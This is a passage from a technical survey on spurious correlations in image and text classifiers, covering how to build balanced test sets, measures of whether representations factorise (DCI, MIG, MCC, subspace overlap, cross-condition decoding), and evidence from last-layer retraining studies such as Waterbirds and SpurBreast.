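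*When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (2026) goes further and pairs the datasets example by example. Its artificial data come in four versions. Some features always agree with the label, while the others have a correlation with it of 0.9, 0.5, 0 or −0.5, depending on the version. Only the signs of this second group of features change between versions. The labels, the noise and every other random draw stay the same, so no difference between the versions can come from luck in sampling. A picture generator can do the same by drawing one set of scenes and repainting some of the objects.

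Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Träuble and colleagues train every configuration with 5 random seeds, and Scimeca and colleagues use 10. Makar and colleagues also redraw the data in their bird experiment, using 20 different splits and pairings of birds and backgrounds. Redrawing is especially useful when some combinations are rare, because the result may depend on which few examples of them were drawn.

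### Two meanings of "balanced"

Two factors can be independent in a test set even if some combinations are more common than others. Makar and colleagues define their ideal test distribution as P(y)P(v), the product of the original frequencies of the label y and the other factor v. The alternative is to give every combination the same share, which produces the same distribution only when each factor is evenly split in the original data.

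Makar and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays shows the difference. They removed many healthy women from the training data, so that 90% of the women, 10% of the men, and 30% of all patients had pneumonia. These rates imply that a quarter of the patients were women.

| | Biased training set | Independent, original frequencies | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 22.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
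| Women without | 2.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Men with pneumonia | 7.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Men without | 67.5% | 52.5% | 25% |
| All with pneumonia | 30% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose a model does not use sex in its predictions, and it detects 60% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients among both women and men. Its accuracy is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 95% = 84.5% on both the biased data and the independent set. With equal shares of pneumonia patients and healthy patients, its accuracy falls to 77.5%. This 7-point drop comes from the change in the base rate, the share of patients who have pneumonia, though a researcher might mistake it for the effect of a learned correlation.

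This pattern of errors is quite likely in practice. A model trained on data in which only 30% of patients have pneumonia will tend to predict "healthy" in uncertain cases, and this causes more errors on a test set with more pneumonia.

In Makar and colleagues' shifted test set, half of the women and half of the men have pneumonia, so the base rate rises from 30% to 50%. They keep this change from distorting their results by reporting the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random healthy one. This measure does not depend on how many patients are ill. Comparing the model with a reference model trained at the same 30% base rate also helps, since the change will affect that model too.

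With equal shares, researchers can measure accuracy on the rare combinations as precisely as on the common ones. They can then weight the four accuracies by whatever shares they like. Dharmasiri and colleagues compute average accuracy this way, using the shares in the original training data as weights.

### Ways to build the test set

If the available data are correlated, researchers can either discard some examples or give them different weights. Makar and colleagues use the weights

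u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

In the X-ray data, a woman with pneumonia gets a weight of 0.33 and a woman without it gets 7, while a man with pneumonia gets 3 and a man without it gets 0.78. These weights give the data the shares in the table's middle column.

Suppose there are 1,000 held-out X-rays with the same bias as the training data. Only 25 show healthy women, who must make up 17.5% of an independent set. Discarding examples until the shares are right leaves 143 images. Weighting keeps all 1,000, but a few get large weights, so the result is only about as precise as one from 430 equally weighted images. (This is the usual approximation, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.) Neither approach works if a combination is absent, because there are no images of it to keep or weight.

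When the factors are continuous, there may be no groups to count. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting, which shuffles one factor among the examples to break the correlation, then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of values from shuffled ones. Pairs that look shuffled, such as a water bird on grass, get a higher weight than typical pairs.

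A learned correlation is easier to see on an anti-correlated test set, where the combinations that are rare in training are common. The restaurant reviews are an extreme case, since every test review breaks the training pattern. A model that relied only on ambiance would score 0% on them, compared with 50% on a balanced set.

Some researchers test one model at a whole range of correlations. For accuracy, this adds less than it seems to. With two evenly split binary factors, accuracy at a test correlation of r is

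(1 + r)/2 × accuracy on common combinations + (1 − r)/2 × accuracy on rare combinations

Accuracy is a linear function of r. A model that scores 95% on the common combinations and 65% on the rare ones will score 92% at r = 0.8, 80% at r = 0 and 68% at r = −0.8, and calculating these scores requires no further test sets. This does not apply to measures such as the AUROC, which compare examples from different combinations with one another.

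Varying the *training* correlation is more informative, because each correlation strength produces a new model. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for recognising sounds over background noise, finds that the gap between ordinary and shifted test data widens as the correlation gets stronger. This suggests that the correlation causes the gap, because unfamiliar test recordings alone would not explain why the gap grows with it. Roth and colleagues vary both the training and test correlations and present the results as a grid.

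A more direct test changes one factor, for instance by repainting a triangle, and keeps the rest of the picture fixed. A generator can produce exact pairs of original and changed pictures, but pairs made from photographs are usually approximate. Park and colleagues blurred each photograph and mixed 10% of it with 90% texture, so that the texture remained and the object was barely visible. They could not remove the objects cleanly because CIFAR-10 does not include object outlines.

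### How many test images are enough

The size of the smallest group matters more than the size of the whole test set. If a model's true accuracy is A and a group has n independent images, the 95% interval is about

±1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n)

At 75% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±8.5 percentage points for 100 images, ±3.8 for 500 and ±1.9 for 2,000. The interval for the difference between two models tested on separate sets of images is about 1.4 times as wide, so with 100 images per group, a 10-point difference could be chance. Testing both models on the same images usually narrows this interval, because both tend to fail on the same difficult images.

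The formula assumes that the images are independent, but ten frames of one video, or ten scans of one patient, contain less information than ten unrelated images. The formula also ignores variation between training runs, which adding test images cannot reduce.

### A natural example: SpurBreast

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) builds biased training sets from a collection of breast magnetic resonance images of more than 900 patients with breast cancer. Each scan has about 250 slices on average, and the task is to tell slices that contain a tumour from slices that do not. Won and colleagues left out the slices next to each tumour because the right label for them is unclear.

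They first set aside 150 random patients for testing. They then split the remaining patients by some property, taking tumour slices only from patients who had it and tumour-free slices only from patients who did not. For one dataset, the tumour slices came from Caucasian patients and the tumour-free slices from Asian patients. The property therefore correlated perfectly with the presence of a tumour in both the training and the validation data. The records covered more than 100 properties, but many were unsuitable because too few patients had them or too many values were missing.

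Won and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on each dataset. The table gives their accuracies in that order. The smallest uncorrelated dataset, with 150 training patients, is the reference.

| Property correlated with tumours | Training images | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (smallest reference set) | 6,490 | 71%, 75% | 77%, 79% |
| Ethnicity | 4,974 | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
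| Menopause | 10,488 | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
| Type of surgery | 7,860 | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |
| Scanner's magnetic field strength | 9,562 | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Vertical flipping of the image | 24,138 | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |

The result for field strength is convincing. The biased set had more images than the smallest reference set, so a shortage of data cannot explain the fall. Won and colleagues also repeated the field-strength and flipping experiments 10 times with different patients and got about 100% in validation and 50% in testing each time. The networks detected a difference between images from 1.5 and 3 tesla scanners that people cannot see.

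The result for ethnicity is less clear. Accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower than in the reference run, but the training set was also almost a quarter smaller than the smallest reference set, which may explain some of the drop.

The test patients were a random sample, with no step to equalise the groups. This balances field strength well, because each patient supplies slices with and without tumours from the same scanner. The published figures for ResNet-50 allow a rough check. The paper labels two columns as predictive values, but they appear to be the accuracies on tumour slices and on tumour-free slices, since their average matches the overall accuracy. For ResNet-50 they are 62% and 41%. Won and colleagues report that the model called all 1.5-tesla images tumours and all 3-tesla images tumour-free. If so, 62% of the tumour slices and 59% of the tumour-free slices came from 1.5-tesla scanners,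 so field strength was nearly independent of whether a slice showed a tumour.

For vertical flipping, the same two columns show 4% and 100%, so ResNet-50 called almost every test image tumour-free, probably because nearly all of them had the orientation that had gone with "no tumour" in training. The test set still meets the definition of balanced, since a factor that never varies is independent of everything. But it leaves half of the combinations of orientation and label untested, and a set with both orientations would have been better.

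For the test set's 6,788 images, the formula gives an interval of about 1 point at 75% accuracy, but those images come from only 150 patients. If the model got either all or none of each patient's slices right, the interval would be nearly 7 points. The true interval is somewhere in between, which is narrow enough to detect a fall to 52% but perhaps too wide to interpret the smaller differences in the table.

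### A complete design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier distinguishes shape from colour, and can generate pictures of red and blue triangles and circles with varying sizes, positions and backgrounds. One reasonable design uses four training sets of 20,000 pictures each.

| Correlation | Red triangles | Blue circles | Blue triangles | Red circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
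| 0 (control) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.4 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.8 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 9,750 | 9,750 | 250 | 250 |

All four sets use the same 20,000 scenes, and only the colours of some objects differ. To get from the control set to a correlation of 0.8, for example, the researcher repaints 8,000 objects. Shape and colour stay evenly split throughout, so the base rates do not change. The researcher could add a fifth set with a correlation of 1 to find out which factor the model relies on, but should report it separately.

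For validation, the researcher draws another 2,000 scenes and colours them with the same correlation as the model's training set. The researcher uses these pictures to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training. Tuning on balanced pictures instead would let information about the test influence the model. If the researcher does so for comparison, those pictures must not come from the test set.

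The test set has 4,000 new scenes, half with triangles and half with circles. The generator draws each scene once in red and once in blue, which gives 8,000 pictures, 2,000 for each combination of shape and colour. The two pictures of each scene differ only in colour, so the test set can be used to measure both accuracy on balanced data and the effect of changing the colour.

The researcher trains 10 models on each set, using the same 10 random seeds, and compares each biased model with the control model that has the same seed. It is worth swapping the colours in half of the runs, so that most triangles are blue, in case red triangles are easier to recognise. For every model, the researcher records the accuracy on each of the four combinations and saves the representations of the test pictures to fit probes to them later.

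## Measuring whether the representation is factorised

Accuracy on the balanced test set measures how often a model is wrong, but not how it stores the two factors, so researchers also examine its representation. Most measures of a representation were designed for independent factors, and can score a good representation too low or a bad one too high when the factors are correlated.

Suppose an encoder copies a person's height into one dimension and their foot length into another, with no noise or mixing, so the representation is perfectly factorised. A researcher then examines it on a sample of people whose height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8.

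Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Here those directions are the sum and the difference of the two factors, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so a single component accounts for 90% of the variance and the model seems to represent "size" and little else. A probe that predicts foot length from the height dimension alone has an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.8² = 0.64, so the height dimension seems to contain foot length too.

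On a balanced sample, each component holds 50% of the variance and the probe's R² is 0. The encoder is the same in both cases, so all the apparent dependence came from the sample.

The researcher needs balanced data both to fit the probe and to test it. Even though the encoder has not learned the correlation, a probe fitted on the correlated sample learns it and predicts foot length as 0.8 times height. On balanced data its squared error is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, which gives an R² of −0.64, worse than guessing the average for everyone.

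### Aligned, mixed and lost factors

Researchers use "entangled" for representations that differ in important ways. In an *aligned* representation, each factor has its own dimension. A *mixed* representation contains both factors in full but spreads them over shared dimensions. For example, if one dimension holds the sum of height and foot length and another holds their difference, a linear readout can recover both factors by adding and subtracting. A factor is *lost* if no readout can fully recover it. This happens to both factors if the model keeps only their sum, and to foot length if it keeps only height.

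The table gives the R² of a linear probe that uses all the dimensions, fitted and tested on the same kind of data.

| Representation | Balanced data: height, foot length | Correlation of 0.8: height, foot length |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned: height and foot length | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Mixed: sum and difference | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Lost: sum only | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Lost: height only | 1, 0 | 1, 0.64 |

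On correlated data, the "size" representation in the third row seems to preserve nearly everything about both factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested common measures on artificial representations with known structure and found the same problem, that probes partly recover a dropped factor from the factors correlated with it. The paper still recommends R² for correlated factors because R² does not change with the correlation when a representation keeps everything. But R² does not distinguish an aligned representation from a mixed one.

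### Scores for single dimensions

The *DCI score* stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher first fits a probe for each factor, using all the dimensions at once. Träuble and colleagues use gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and fit them on 10,000 examples. The probe gives each dimension an importance for predicting each factor. For dimension i, the researcher converts the importances into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and computes

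Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d

where H is entropy and d is the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the dimension helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. Disentanglement is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each dimension's total importance. Completeness is the same calculation for each factor across the dimensions, so it is low when a factor is spread out. Informativeness measures how well the probes predict. Many papers report only disentanglement and call it "the DCI score".

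For height and foot length, disentanglement is 1 for the aligned representation and 0 for the sum and difference. But the score can be too low on correlated data if the representation is noisy. If the representation consists of the two noisy measurements from the Gaussian example, a linear probe fitted on the correlated data has the same weights as in that example, 0.81 and 0.14, so disentanglement is about 0.40. On balanced data the weights are 0.91 and 0, so disentanglement is 1.

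Disentanglement also does not fall when a representation loses a factor; only informativeness does. Joshi and colleagues prove, for independent factors, that a factor no dimension predicts has no importance for any dimension and so drops out of the weighted average. A representation that had lost nine of its ten factors still got a perfect disentanglement score.

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) measures how much information each dimension has about a factor, then takes the difference between the best dimension and the second best:

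MIG = average over factors of (I_best − I_second) / H(factor)

Suppose shape and colour each have two equally common values and a correlation of 0.8. If one dimension holds shape and another holds colour, the shape dimension has 1 bit of information about shape and the colour dimension has 0.53 bits, so MIG is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. On balanced data, the same representation scores 1. MIG can also be too high. A single dimension with four values, one for each combination of shape and colour, holds both factors but still scores 1 if the other dimensions have no information about either.

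To compute the *FactorVAE score*, the researcher generates batches of pictures in which one factor stays fixed and the others vary, and finds the dimension of the representation that varies least in each batch relative to its usual variance. A majority-vote classifier then predicts from that dimension which factor was fixed, and its accuracy is the score. The method requires a generator, or enough labelled pictures to assemble the batches.

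The FactorVAE score can be perfect for a representation that clearly mixes the factors. Suppose one dimension holds height plus half of foot length, and the other holds foot length plus half of height. With height fixed, the first dimension keeps 20% of its usual variance and the second keeps 80%, so in large batches the classifier always identifies the fixed factor correctly. The older BetaVAE score uses a linear classifier instead of a vote. Träuble and colleagues point out that it can be perfect even for a linear transformation of the true factors. The SAP score resembles MIG, but compares the two best dimensions by how well each predicts a factor instead of by their mutual information with it.

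The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each factor with a different dimension, choosing the pairs that give the highest correlations, and averages the absolute values of those correlations. Joshi and colleagues found that 25 of 62 papers on causal representation learning and a related field used MCC, compared with 9 that used R² and 2 that used DCI. For the leaning representation just described, MCC is 0.89 on balanced data and 0.98 on data where the factors have a correlation of 0.8. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for representations like this one, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1.

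They state this result for linear mixtures in general, but the sum and difference are an exception. For these, MCC is 0.71 on balanced data and 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8, and it approaches 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. This matters because Träuble and colleagues' models often learned something close to a sum and a difference when the correlation was strong. MCC can therefore be too high or too low on correlated data.

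Hu and Chen use uncorrelated test data to measure the mutual information between the parts of the representation that belong to different factors. They also report how much error remains when a probe predicts the factors, because a representation made of random noise would have no mutual information between its parts either. This error helps identify methods that make the parts independent by discarding information about the factors. In their experiments, methods without an independence constraint kept more information about the factors but had more mutual information between the parts.

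Large representations can inflate both MCC and DCI scores. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for random numbers with half as many dimensions as examples. They advise having at least ten examples per dimension and always reporting the score of a random representation for comparison. The 8,000 test pictures in the design described earlier would be enough for 800 dimensions, but a layer with 4,096 would need about 41,000. For linearly mixed representations, DCI's disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were still mixed.

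### Why a global score can miss a merged pair

Träuble and colleagues computed the standard scores for models trained with different strengths of correlation. They expected the scores to fall as the correlation grew, but found no clear trend with either correlated or uncorrelated samples. Balanced data are therefore necessary but not sufficient for measuring whether a representation is factorised. They attribute the missing trend partly to averaging, because the scores cover all the factors and only one pair was correlated.

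This effect can be large. Suppose four of the six factors in Shapes3D have one dimension each, while object size and viewing angle share two dimensions equally. For each shared dimension, Dᵢ is 1 − log 2 / log 6 = 0.61. If all six dimensions have the same weight, the overall score is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.61) / 6 = 0.87, which most readers would consider good, even though the score calculated for size and angle alone is 0.

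When Träuble and colleagues restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, DCI did track the entanglement, but the other scores still showed a weak trend or none.

Some recent work still relies on global scores. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* reports results for Shapes3D with zero, one, two and three correlated pairs, using σ = 0.1 (a correlation of about 0.94). The DCI scores are 0.84, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80, and the paper concludes that the method is robust. The result for three pairs supports this to some extent, since a model that had merged all three pairs equally would score about 0.61. The result for one pair is much weaker evidence, because merging a single pair would lower a perfect score by only 0.13, and the scores without any correlation already had a spread of about 0.11 across three training runs. The FactorVAE score was highest with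 two correlated pairs.

Träuble and colleagues use a *pairwise entanglement score* to look at pairs of factors directly. They start from the same importances as DCI and draw a graph with the factors on one side and the dimensions on the other. Each line between a factor and a dimension is weighted by the dimension's importance for that factor. The score for two factors is the highest threshold at which a path still joins them after all lines with weights below the threshold are deleted.

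For example, suppose the importances are as follows.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Object size | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Viewing angle | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The path through dimension 1 breaks when the threshold passes 0.40, and the path through dimension 2 breaks at 0.35, so the score is 0.40. If size depended almost entirely on dimension 1 and angle on dimension 2, and the other dimension had an importance of 0.03 in each case, the score would be 0.03.

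There is no fixed score above which two factors count as entangled. Two factors that share a single dimension completely can score 1, but two spread evenly over two dimensions score 0.5. A path may also run through a third factor, so two factors can score high without sharing a dimension. Träuble and colleagues therefore compare the correlated pair with the median of the other pairs, and with the same pair in models trained without the correlation. They also calculate a version from mutual information instead of importances, but its scale is different. For the MPI3D pair without any correlation, the average was 0.49 with mutual information and 0.16 with importances.

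### Measures for subspaces

In a large network, a factor rarely has its own dimension and may need several, so measuring factorisation means checking whether each factor has its own set of directions.

The simplest approach is to count principal components. Shai and colleagues count how many are needed to explain 95% of the variance, and compare this with the counts they expect for a factored and a joint representation. The count needs no labels, but it depends on the sample. In the example of height and foot length, one component explains 90% of the variance on correlated data, but balanced data requires two. The count also depends on scale. If the height dimension had ten times the spread of the foot-length dimension, one component would explain 99% of the variance even on balanced data, and foot length would seem to be missing.

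A count does not show which factor lies in which direction. To find out, Shai and colleagues vary one factor at a time while holding the others fixed, collect the activations, and subtract their average, which removes whatever the fixed factors contribute. They repeat this for many settings of the fixed factors, pool the results, and take the main principal components as the varied factor's subspace. This is easy for colour when the test set contains every scene once in red and once in blue, because the difference between the two activations is the effect of repainting the object.

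If researchers cannot hold the other factors fixed, they can fit a linear regression from the activations to all the factors and use the directions of its coefficients. Shai and colleagues warn that an accurate regression alone does not show that the subspaces are separate.

The *overlap* between two subspaces A and B is

overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θ's are the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other.

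This measure distinguishes two kinds of mixed representation. In the sum-and-difference representation, a change in height moves the point along one diagonal and a change in foot length moves it along the other. The diagonals are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. The representation is factorised into subspaces, even though its DCI disentanglement is 0. In the leaning representation, where each dimension holds one factor plus half of the other, the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, so the overlap is 0.64.

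Shai and colleagues also compare the sum of the factors' dimensions with the dimension of their combined subspace. If the sum is larger, the factors must share directions. If the two are equal, the subspaces are not necessarily at right angles, though Shai and colleagues treat equality as a sign that they are. For example, two lines at 60° have one dimension each and span two dimensions together, but their overlap is 0.25.

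*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) offers a local version for two continuous factors x and y. Let g_xx and g_yy be the squared lengths of the changes in the representation when x or y moves slightly, and g_xy the inner product of the two changes. The score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

averaged over many values of x and y. The paper presents scores near 1 as a sign of separate directions. But the score can never fall below 0.5, even if x and y move the representation in exactly the same direction. If x also has ten times the effect of y, the score is 0.90. Researchers should therefore check the lengths as well, since a high score may only mean that the model barely represents one factor.

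### Testing a decoder under new conditions

A measure from neuroscience directly tests whether a representation of one factor stays the same when another changes. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) calls it *cross-condition generalisation performance*. To apply it to shape and colour, a researcher fits a linear decoder (a probe) to tell triangles from circles using only red objects, tests it on blue ones, then repeats this with the colours swapped and averages the two results.

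An ordinary decoder, which is fitted and tested on all four combinations, can score well even if the representation isn't factorised. If the encoder placed the four combinations at random in a space with many dimensions, some plane would separate both kinds of triangle from both kinds of circle, so the decoder would score close to 100% if there was little noise. But the difference between red triangles and red circles would be unrelated to the difference between blue ones, so cross-condition accuracy would average 50%.

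Bernardi and colleagues found such a case in the brain. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned to respond to four images. The right response to an image depended on which of two contexts was in force, and this changed without warning. Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition accuracy was at chance. Just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy in the anterior cingulate cortex was similar, but cross-condition accuracy was about 80%. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for context was lower in all three brain areas studied, while ordinary accuracy did not change significantly.

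The same researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as greater than 4 or not. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For nearly all of these splits, an ordinary decoder could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, so its accuracy would have given a researcher little idea of what the network had been trained to do. Cross-condition accuracy was above chance only for the two splits the network had been trained on.

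*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that ordinary decoding of shape did not change as the animals learned, but decoders fitted on one set of stimuli became better at decoding shape from another set.

Rotating a representation does not affect cross-condition accuracy, so the sum and difference do as well as the aligned representation, but stretching or slanting the representation can affect it. Suppose that changing a circle into a triangle and changing a red object into a blue one both move the representation by 1 unit, in directions 45° apart. A decoder fitted on red objects puts its boundary halfway between circle and triangle, 0.5 units from each (assuming equal noise in all directions). Changing a circle from red to blue moves it 0.71 units in the circle-to-triangle direction, past the boundary, so the decoder gets every blue circle wrong and every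 blue triangle right, and scores 50% on blue objects. A decoder fitted on both colours could still separate the shapes perfectly.

Bernardi and colleagues' *parallelism score* compares the direction from circle to triangle among red objects with the corresponding direction among blue ones. In this example the two directions are identical, so the score is 1. A high parallelism score usually goes with high cross-condition accuracy, but the example shows why researchers should report both.

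Accuracy well below chance (50%) is also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* fitted a decoder to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. The decoder was 73% accurate for the position of the prey the person had chosen to pursue, but only 32% accurate for the prey they had not chosen. The 32% means that the brain represented left and right along a similar direction for the unchosen prey, but reversed. Averaging the two figures would give about 50% and hide both effects.

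Because the decoder is fitted on a single colour, it cannot learn to use colour as a clue to shape. But if most red objects are triangles, it may learn to favour "triangle", so the researcher should still use equal numbers of each shape.

Perfect factorisation limits what a linear decoder can separate, which gives one more test. If the representation has only one direction for shape and one for colour, the four combinations form a rectangle, and no linear decoder can separate red triangles and blue circles from the other two combinations. If a linear decoder can separate them, the representation has at least one extra dimension for how the factors combine, like the third number in the joint representation of two shapes and two colours. Bernardi and colleagues average a decoder's accuracy over all even splits of the conditions and call the result *shattering dimensionality*. They found brain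 areas where both shattering dimensionality and cross-condition accuracy were high, so a representation can be partly factorised and still encode combinations.

### Choosing a measure

None of these measures shows what happens when someone alters the representation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used an extended version of DCI to examine features they had extracted from two language models. Most features were related to only one concept, such as tense or sentiment, so disentanglement was high. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over about ten features. Despite the high disentanglement, changing the feature most closely related to one concept often changed other concepts too. Anyone who wants to edit one factor alone therefore has to test the edit.

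For the other questions, the reference model's score on the same balanced data is the natural baseline, because even a model trained without the correlation rarely has a perfectly factorised representation.

| Question | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a readout still recover both factors? | R² or accuracy of a probe that uses all dimensions | Balanced data for fitting and testing |
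| Does each dimension hold only one of the two factors? | DCI disentanglement for that pair alone, with informativeness | Balanced data and few dimensions |
| Which of many factors have merged? | Pairwise entanglement score | Labels for all factors, and other pairs to compare with |
| Does each factor have its own directions? | Overlap between subspaces | Examples in which one factor varies and the rest stay fixed |
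| Is one factor represented in the same way whatever the value of the other? | Cross-condition accuracy and parallelism score | Enough examples of every combination |
| Does changing one part of the representation change only one factor? | A direct edit, followed by a measurement of all factors | A way to alter the representation and run the rest of the model |

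## Finding out whether the encoder or the readout carries the correlation

A model can fail on balanced data even though its encoder represents the factors separately. Suppose the encoder has one dimension for shape and another for colour, and the final layer predicts shape by adding the two. This works well on the biased training set, because most triangles are red, but on the balanced set the model gets many blue triangles wrong. New weights in the final layer would fix the problem, but they would not help if the encoder had dropped shape altogether.

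### Crossing two encoders with two readouts

To separate these cases, researchers can train one encoder on biased data and another on balanced data, then freeze both. They fit two new readouts to each encoder, one on biased data and one on balanced data, and test all four combinations on the same balanced set. The table shows the clearest patterns, using invented accuracies. A "biased" encoder or readout is one trained on biased data.

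| Biased encoder, biased readout | Biased encoder, balanced readout | Balanced encoder, biased readout | Balanced encoder, balanced readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 90% | The readout carries the correlation, and the biased encoder has kept the factor |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% | The biased encoder has lost the factor or made it hard to read |
| 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Balanced data for either part are enough |
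| 70% | 70% | 70% | 90% | Both parts need balanced data |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | The factor is hard to recognise even without the bias |

The usual comparison between a biased model and its reference model covers only the first and last combinations, so it shows how much accuracy falls but not how much of the fall comes from the encoder or the readout. Often both contribute. If the four accuracies were 70%, 85%, 75% and 90%, balancing the readout's data would add 15 points with either encoder, and balancing the encoder's data would add 5 points with either readout.

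In the Gaussian example of height and foot length, if both encoders pass on the two noisy measurements unchanged, the whole 3.3-point gap between the biased model and its reference model on balanced data comes from the readout. If the biased encoder instead keeps only the sum of the measurements, it still explains 85% of the variance on correlated data, but on balanced data it explains only 45%, whichever readout is used.

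The two readout sets should have the same size and base rates, and should not overlap with the encoders' training data or the test set. Refitting the readout in the biased–biased combination is also better than keeping the model's original final layer. Otherwise the four results may differ because of how the readouts were trained as well as what they were trained on.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested three of these combinations on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% after further training on birds whose background matched their type 95% of the time, and 91.9% when it was trained on balanced data instead.

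However, the two networks scored 93.7% and 94.7% on birds against a plain grey background. Even a network trained without counterexamples, which scored only 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures, reached 94% on the grey ones. The networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead trained a network to recognise the background, it relied too much on the bird.

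They next discarded the biased network's final layer and used logistic regression to fit a new one on a small balanced set. In these runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as the network trained entirely on balanced data. On CelebA it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to appear in contradictions, it rose less, from 65.9% to 74.7%.

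Kirichenko and colleagues got better results from refitting on held-out examples than on reused training examples. They balanced the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones, repeated this ten times with different random subsets, and averaged the resulting weights. Because the balanced set was small compared with the number of features, they also used a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

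Waterbirds is weak evidence about whether an encoder can learn a factor from biased data, because the pretrained encoders tested on it could distinguish the birds before the biased training began. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used balanced data to fit a readout to a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds. The readout reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the encoder had also been trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network with more pretraining, the figures were 94% and 94.3%.

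Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with "Dominoes" pictures avoid this problem because the networks start from random weights. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to classify, such as a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The label depends on the bottom half. When the two halves were perfectly correlated in training, the networks used only the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A readout trained on balanced data could still distinguish 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy.

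But an encoder trained only on the top halves also did well. With a new readout, it classified the bottom digits with 92.5% accuracy, the clothes with 92.1% and the vehicles with 61.4%. Under perfect correlation, the biased encoders did no better than this on clothes and vehicles, so there is no evidence that they had learned features specific to either. At correlation levels of 95% and 99%, the biased encoders beat this baseline on all three tasks. A few counterexamples in the training data were apparently enough for the encoder to learn the harder factor, even though the final layer still gave it too little weight.

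Izmailov and colleagues also asked whether special training methods produce better encoders. They compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which reduces the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, the networks' own readouts scored 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With balanced readouts, the scores were 91.1% and 90%, so group DRO had mostly improved the final layer. Across six datasets of images and text, no special method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once the readout was balanced.

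### Later evidence, and cases where the encoder matters

These experiments did not include a balanced encoder with a biased readout. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested that combination in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the balance of the encoder's and the readout's training data separately, from equal groups to rare groups a twentieth the size of the common ones (a correlation of about 0.90), and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy when its data were better balanced than the encoder's and lowered it when they were worse balanced. The resulting accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained on data with the readout's balance, especially on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. This matches the first row of the table, although these networks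 were pretrained too.

Hill and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies found gains from refitting on data that seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In some cases, the refitting procedure gave extra weight to examples that were difficult for the network, which tend to come from the rare groups. In others, the held-out data were more balanced than the training data, as with the Waterbirds validation set, so researchers need to check the balance of the readout data they use. Equal groups do not always give the best worst-group accuracy, which fell on MultiNLI as the groups approached equal size.

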